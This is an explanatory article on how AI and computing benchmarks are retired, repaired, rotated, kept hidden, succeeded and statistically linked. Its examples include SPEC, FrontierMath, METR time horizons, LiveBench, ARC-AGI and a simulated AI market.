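| Until 10 August | Results from either suite |
| 10 August to 2 November | A 2017 result only with a 2026 result from the same machine |
| After 2 November | No new 2017 results |
| 17 November | Suite retired, technical support over |

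The middle step lasted 12 weeks and, according to SPEC, was meant to fill the website with results from the new suite. In the toy model of competing tests, developers stay with the old test until they expect a quarter of the others to move. SPEC's rule gets past that threshold by requiring any company that wants to publish a score from the old suite on the site to publish one from the new suite too. SPEC used the same method with an earlier suite, from November 2006 to February 2007.

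SPEC keeps old results on its *Retired Benchmarks* page for historical purposes, and companies can still buy some of the old suites. A company can also keep using the 2017 suite privately or publish new results elsewhere, but SPEC requires those publications to state plainly that the suite has been retired. SPEC also restricts comparisons between the results of different benchmarks, so a company can't claim that its old score beats a rival's new one.

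SPEC can impose these conditions because it sells the suites under a licence, which costs most new customers $1,000. Creators of AI benchmarks usually put their files online for free and want as many people as possible to use them. They can ask a developer to write "retired" next to a score, but no contract requires the developer to comply.

Other computing bodies replace their tests at different speeds. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), a consortium that tests database systems, introduced its TPC-C test in 1992, and companies were still publishing records on it in 2025. MLCommons runs MLPerf, which measures how fast computers train and run AI models. It holds regular rounds and replaces individual tests between them. For the November 2025 training round, for example, it replaced BERT, a language model from 2018, with a small Llama 3.1 model. MLPerf is probably the closer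 model for AI evaluation, since members can expect changes every round and don't have to treat each one as a crisis.

### Could an industry body do this for AI?

SPEC's members include the companies whose products it tests. Technical subcommittees develop the benchmarks and the rules for running them, and a steering committee oversees their work. insideHPC's *Inspur Re-Elected as Member of SPEC OSSC* (2020) lists Intel, AMD, IBM, Oracle and Inspur among the steering committee's members and describes the committee as responsible for decisions on testing standards. SPEC's president, David Reiner, is also AMD's main representative on the group that produces the CPU tests.

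Even so, SPEC has acted against one of its largest members. In early 2024 it found that an Intel compiler, the software that turns a program's source code into instructions for the processor, used prior knowledge of one test's code and data to speed up that test, an optimisation with little use elsewhere. Tom's Hardware ran the headline *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*, and ServeTheHome found more than 2,000 results with a note explaining the problem. SPEC left the notes public and stopped publishing results that used the optimisation.

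The ruling against Intel's compiler is encouraging because the compiler's trick was the hardware equivalent of training on the test. It may also show that rivals police each other well. On a committee of competitors, many members have a motive to look for such tricks, and this ruling helped AMD, which competes directly with Intel. The ruling can still be correct even though it benefited other members.

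Members' votes on retiring a test could still depend on their rankings. Suppose eight AI developers vote on whether to replace a test, and each votes for the change only if its own rank would improve. Whichever test is better, they would vote seven to one in favour if the change dropped the leader to last place and moved everyone else up one, and seven to one against if it lifted the last-place developer to first and moved everyone else down one. Setting fixed retirement dates before anyone knows how the models will rank would remove much of this problem.

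SPEC could establish what Intel's compiler did, but a committee for AI benchmarks couldn't easily prove that a model had learned the test, because AI companies keep their training data secret. Its member companies would have to give an independent auditor access to that data, and they have strong commercial reasons to refuse.

AI tests also lose their standing faster. SPEC's 2017 suite lasted more than nine years, while OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro lasted four and a half months. A 12-week transition would have taken more than half of that time. A body governing AI tests would need to suspend a test quickly when someone finds a serious leak and hear the appeal afterwards, as in San Joaquin and colleagues' chemistry example.

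Rivalry between companies also protects some tests better than others. One company's inflated score on a coding benchmark hurts its competitors, so they have a reason to expose it. But every company benefits if a test that decides whether a model needs costly safeguards is lenient. An industry body would therefore suit ordinary comparisons of ability much better than safety thresholds, where people who don't sell models should have the deciding vote.

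## How can a test be updated or replaced without losing comparability?

Suppose a developer's old model scored 70% on last year's edition of a test, and its new model scores 76% on this year's. The 6 extra points may come from a better model, easier questions or both. To find out, somebody has to run both models on the same edition, or at least run one model on both editions.

Maintainers have five main ways to keep a test useful, and each connects old scores to new ones differently:

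| Method | What connects old and new scores | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repair faulty items and number the versions | Unchanged items, and stored answers that can be graded again | Scores from the old version stay in circulation |
| Replace some questions regularly | Questions kept from the previous edition | Constant writing and retesting |
| Keep the questions hidden | The same questions, which stay usable for longer | Outsiders can't check them |
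| Issue a harder successor | Models or people that took both tests | Scores restart near zero |
| Link tests statistically | Models that took several tests | The result depends on assumptions |

### Repairing a test and numbering the versions

FrontierMath, made by Epoch AI, contains original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours. Epoch groups them into four tiers of difficulty. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised corrected scores after a human review. Version 2 followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes:

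| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |

The 147 problems that Epoch corrected or removed made up 42% of the original set. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models ranked similarly on version 2, but all scores were higher. Higher scores would be expected if many of the errors had caused the grader to reject correct answers.

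Version 1 may have made the leading models look much weaker than they were. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score on Tiers 1–3 was about 57%. The results in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* imply that GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 50% on those tiers, so it may have solved most of the sound problems.

There is a limit to how much a repair can raise a score. Suppose a model passed p of n problems, and the maintainer then corrected c problems and removed r. If the model does no better on the unchanged problems, then:

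maximum new score = (p + c) / (n − r)

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a marketing agency, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on Tier 4 before the repair and 72.5% after it. The original Tier 4 had 48 private problems, so 35% is about 17 passes. The repair corrected 12 problems and removed 7. If GPT-5.5 had failed all of these at first and then solved every corrected one, its score would have risen to (17 + 12)/(48 − 7), or 71%, so the repair alone does not quite explain the reported rise. Either the agency's figures are slightly off or the two runs differed in some other way, such as their settings or luck.

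A repair takes little work if only the stored answer was wrong, because the evaluator can regrade the models' old answers. If the question itself changes, the models have to attempt it again, and some old models may no longer be available. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch used both approaches for a smaller fix in January 2026, regrading old runs and rerunning models on one problem.

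METR's correction of March 2026 required no new runs, because the mistake was in the calculation. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the calculation had included a penalty that made every curve too shallow.

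For a strong model, most tasks in the suite are shorter than its horizon. Its results on those tasks largely determine the curve, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks. The formula then gives a horizon of 3 × 4^(1/β) hours, which is 12 hours if β is 1.0 and 9.5 hours if β is 1.2. The steeper curve thus cuts the horizon by about a fifth, similar to the largest cuts METR made to recent models' horizons.

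The penalty tended to have the opposite effect on weak models, making their horizons too short, so the mistake had exaggerated the growth from old models to new ones. The FrontierMath errors, by contrast, lowered every model's score.

The corrected horizons still depend on the choice of curve. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The altered results were better, but removing the failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper, which shortened the estimate. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, so even a 20% correction is small by comparison.

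After a test is repaired, the main risk is that people will compare scores from different versions. If a reader compares last year's model on FrontierMath version 1 with this year's model on version 2, score gains from the corrected problems will look like progress. Epoch keeps the old results on a separate page marked "old". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* offers both the 2025 and the 2026 series and dates every change. These labels help only if people copy them with the score.

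### Replacing questions on a schedule

LiveBench, launched in 2024, replaces some of its questions regularly instead of waiting for someone to find a fault. Its makers draw on recent material, such as mathematics contests, research papers and news articles, so that models are less likely to have seen the answers. They planned to renew the whole test about every six months.

If a maintainer replaces only part of a test at a time, the remaining questions show whether the new ones are harder. Suppose a test has 600 questions and the maintainer replaces 100. The same model takes both editions:

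| Questions | Old edition | New edition |
|---|---|---|
| 500 kept in both editions | 400 correct | 400 correct |
| 100 replaced | 80 correct | 68 correct |
| Total | 80% | 78% |

The model scored the same on the questions that were kept, so the whole 2-point fall comes from the replacements. An older model that nobody can run any more can still be compared with a new one on the 500 shared questions if someone saved its answer to each question.

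After six such replacements, the first and latest editions have no questions in common. To compare them, the maintainer can add up the monthly adjustments, but the errors accumulate. If the errors are independent and each adjustment has a standard error of 1 point, the sum of twelve adjustments has a standard error of √12, or about 3.5 points, which is larger than many gaps between leading models.

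Rerunning every model on every edition avoids this problem, but it is expensive. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites a leaderboard that cost $40,000 to run once, with nine models and nine benchmarks. It also cites an estimate that the cost of testing frontier models is growing 3- to 18-fold each year.

A developer can also change a model without changing its name. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. An evaluator who retests "GPT-4" may therefore be testing a different system. GardenBench is a set of about 100 everyday tasks that costs less than $50 to run, and its makers run it daily to catch such changes. In two weeks of August 2026, scores moved enough from day to day to change the ranking, although some of this was presumably random.

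A maintainer can also add tasks without removing many old ones. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated how long the rest would take, so the new tasks also added uncertainty.

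### Keeping the questions hidden

A hidden test can keep the same questions for years, so its scores stay comparable without adjustment. Models can still saturate it, and its scores remain meaningful only if the people who can see the questions don't train models on them.

FrontierMath is hidden from the public, but OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of its questions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems believed only Epoch would use them. OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal.

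To make up for this, Epoch withholds some material from OpenAI too. It compared GPT-5.4 Pro's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its results on the others:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems in version 1 | 290 | 48 |
| Questions OpenAI had | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI had | 237 | 28 |
| Score where OpenAI had the solution | 52% | 25% |
| Score where it did not | 42% | 55% |

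Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, and the Tier 4 difference is the opposite of what a leak would cause. But the check is weak, because the standard error of the difference on Tiers 1–3 is about 7.6 points, so the difference would have to reach about 15 points to be significant. OpenAI also had all the questions in those tiers and could in principle have hired mathematicians to solve the ones it had no solutions for.

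Published mathematics can also make a question easier than intended, even when the question itself is kept private. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The rules allow models to look up papers, but the problem's author hadn't known about this one.

METR also measured the effect of leaving out its public tasks, which make up about 15% of its suite. This cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, while for most other models the change was within 5 to 10%. METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result, though contamination could also produce such a drop. Almost all of the effect came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning tasks, all public. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any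 of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 was also strong on similar tasks elsewhere. Comparing public and hidden items is a good test for leaks only if both groups contain the same kinds of task.

Outsiders can check much less. Epoch has published 12 FrontierMath problems with records of how models attempted them, but readers can't inspect the other 326, which may be one reason so many errors lasted until 2026. Publishing a test doesn't guarantee quick correction, though. MMLU's questions were public for years before researchers measured how many were wrong. A maintainer could let independent experts audit a hidden test under a confidentiality agreement. Evaluators can also limit what each published score reveals, as the Ladder does, and restrict who sees the questions during testing. When METR runs an openly available model on its private tasks, it uses only hosting companies that agree not to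 keep the data.

### A simulated market with hidden tests

Hidden tests may also affect which abilities developers invest in. In October 2026, Dave and colleagues published a simulation of the AI market that they could run once with public tests and once with hidden ones, which is impossible in the real market. It includes six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, the news media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. It runs for 40 monthly rounds and begins with four benchmarks, and the researchers add nine more. Language models make the decisions for the companies, the funders and the regulator in one mode, while all actors follow fixed rules in the other.

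Each company's model has six abilities, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these abilities plus some noise, and customer satisfaction is a sum weighted by what customers need. For each benchmark, the researchers take the published score and subtract the satisfaction of the customers whose needs most closely match the benchmark. A large positive gap means that the score overstates how satisfied those customers are.

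Dave and colleagues compared a market where all 13 benchmarks were public with one where all were hidden. With language models making the decisions, the gap shrank on ten benchmarks and grew on three: Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. It grew on those three in all ten pairs of runs. With fixed rules and 50 runs per market, the gap shrank on nine benchmarks and grew on four.

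Secrecy alone didn't produce this pattern. In the simulation, a hidden test also gives slightly different weights to the abilities than its public version does. Clinical Reasoning mainly measures knowledge, but the companies have invested more in reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole reward it. Suppose a model scores 80 for reasoning and 50 for knowledge:

| | Public test | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
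| Weight on knowledge | 65% | 50% |
| Weight on reasoning | 35% | 50% |
| Benchmark score | 60.5 | 65.0 |
| Customer satisfaction | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Gap | 2.5 | 7.0 |

The score rises even though the model hasn't changed. When Dave and colleagues hid the tests but kept the public weights, the consistent pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in only 40 to 70% of runs. This suggests that maintainers who replace public questions with hidden ones should check that both sets test the same mix of abilities.

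The numbers ten and three are weak evidence about real benchmarks, because the researchers chose the weights, the customers' needs and the order in which benchmarks appear. When they added a test of specialist knowledge to the opening set, Clinical and Legal Reasoning no longer widened in the runs with fixed rules. When they counted only customers with a strong interest in safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched between narrowing and widening. They call the simulation "a hypothesis generator rather than a predictor", and their hypothesis still needs to be tested on real leaderboards.

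### Issuing a harder successor

When the best models are close to a test's ceiling, repairing or hiding the questions won't separate them for long. The usual response is a harder test, often with a related name. GLUE came out in 2018, and by mid-2019 the best systems had passed its human score of 87.1. Its makers had already prepared SuperGLUE, on which people scored 89.8 and the first strong systems scored nearly 20 points less. They kept two of GLUE's tasks and replaced the rest. Systems took longer to pass the human score on SuperGLUE, but they did so in early 2021.

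Human scores provide a rough link between GLUE and SuperGLUE. When a system scores 1 point above people on GLUE and 18 points below them on SuperGLUE, a reader can see that the new test is harder for machines and that the system hasn't become worse. But the link depends on who the people were and how hard they tried, since a specialist and a hurried online worker may score very differently.

ARC-AGI changed more radically. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation and has to work out the rule. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 solved about half of the tasks in version 1 and fewer than 3% of those in version 2. Version 3 replaced the grids with games and scores models on how efficiently they play. A score of 60% on version 3 therefore doesn't mean the model solved 60% of the games, and plotting all three versions on the same scale would be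 misleading.

A successor can also repeat its predecessor's faults, as SWE-Bench Pro did with overly strict tests. If a successor is much too hard at first, nearly every model scores close to zero, so it can't distinguish between them.

Changing the grading may instead get more information from the old questions. *SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) kept the questions and the models' answers from four saturated tests and changed only how the answers were graded. A language model compares two answers at a time in a knockout tournament, using a checklist that becomes more detailed in later rounds. For example, the checklist for a short HumanEval programming task came to include a check that the program rejects 3.0 when it should accept only integers.

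With eight models, the shortcut took about 12 calls to a language model per task, compared with 28 for judging every pair. The two sets of rankings had correlations of 0.83 to 1.00. Both procedures rely on a language model's judgment, so this agreement doesn't show that either ranks the models correctly. The new grading also rewards qualities that the original test didn't measure, so the results aren't comparable with the old scores even though the questions are the same.

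### Putting old and new tests on one scale

If enough models have taken both an old test and its successor, their results can be used to estimate how much harder the new one is. Ho and colleagues applied this idea to 38 benchmarks at once. They assume that each AI model has one level of capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

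A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. As capability rises, the score follows an S-shaped curve, changing quickly in the middle and slowly near 0% and 100%. The slope is low if the test mixes easy and hard questions, and high if all its questions are about equally difficult.

Suppose an old test has difficulty 0, its successor has difficulty 3, and both have a slope of 1:

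| Model | Capability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| B | 4 | 98% | 73% |

Model A took both tests. With a slope of 1, the formula rearranges to C − D = ln(score/(1 − score)). Model A's 88% on the old test puts it 2 units above that test's difficulty, and its 27% on the new test puts it 1 unit below that test's difficulty, so the two tests are 3 units apart. Model B came out later and took only the new test, scoring 73%. That puts it 1 unit above the new test's difficulty, which gives it a capability of 4 and a predicted score of 98% on the old test. Model B's predicted 10-point lead on the old test and its 46-point lead on the new one both correspond to the same 2-unit difference in capability.

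Nobody knows the difficulties or slopes in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them, along with the models' capabilities, from 1,324 scores. These came from 179 models and covered about a fifth of all possible combinations of model and benchmark. A computer searched for the values that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

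They left out models tested on three or fewer of the benchmarks, because the method depends on overlap between the benchmarks that different models were tested on. If one group of models were tested only on the old benchmarks and another only on the new ones, the whole second group could be shifted up or down the scale without making the fit worse.

Overlap is most useful when the shared models score in the middle range on both tests. In the example above, a score of 97% on the old test implies a capability of 3.5 and a predicted 62% on the new one, while 99% implies 4.6 and a predicted 83%. On a 100-question test, two lucky answers could raise a model's score from 97% to 99%. The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most models scored very low on them.

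Faulty questions also distort the scale. If a tenth of the old test's questions are impossible to pass, model A scores 79% instead of 88%, and model B scores 88% instead of 98%. The same formula would then estimate their capabilities at about 1.3 and 2.0 instead of 2 and 4, which underestimates both models and greatly narrows the gap between them. A test should therefore be repaired before it is linked to another one.

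The strongest assumption is that one number can describe a model. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation, which is a reasonably good fit. But some models are much better in some fields than in others. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software ones, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

A specialised model can distort the link between two tests for every other model. Suppose the old test covers mathematics, the new one covers coding, and model A is 1 unit weaker at coding than at mathematics. It then scores 12% on the new test instead of 27%. If it is the only model that took both tests, the new test appears to have a difficulty of 4 instead of 3, which raises every later model's estimated capability by 1 unit. On the scale that Ho and colleagues estimated, the best models took nearly two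 years to improve by that much. Using several shared models with different strengths would reduce the error, but it could still occur if the newest models all specialised in the same area.

Many of the 1,324 scores came from outside sources that used different harnesses, so some apparent differences in capability may come from differences in testing. The method treats each benchmark's average score as one observation, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Using answers to individual questions would avoid this extra weight, but many developers don't publish them.

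A common scale lets researchers study trends that outlast any single test, and Epoch uses the same approach for its regularly updated Capabilities Index. In the historical data, Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress nearly doubled in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they generated artificial data without acceleration, their method still reported one 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a reported acceleration as a reason to investigate further.

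The scale can also be compared with other measures, but the comparison then depends on those measures being right. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicted METR's time horizons well (R² = 0.85) and published a formula for converting one into the other. METR has since enlarged its suite and corrected its calculation, so the formula needs refitting to the revised horizons before use.
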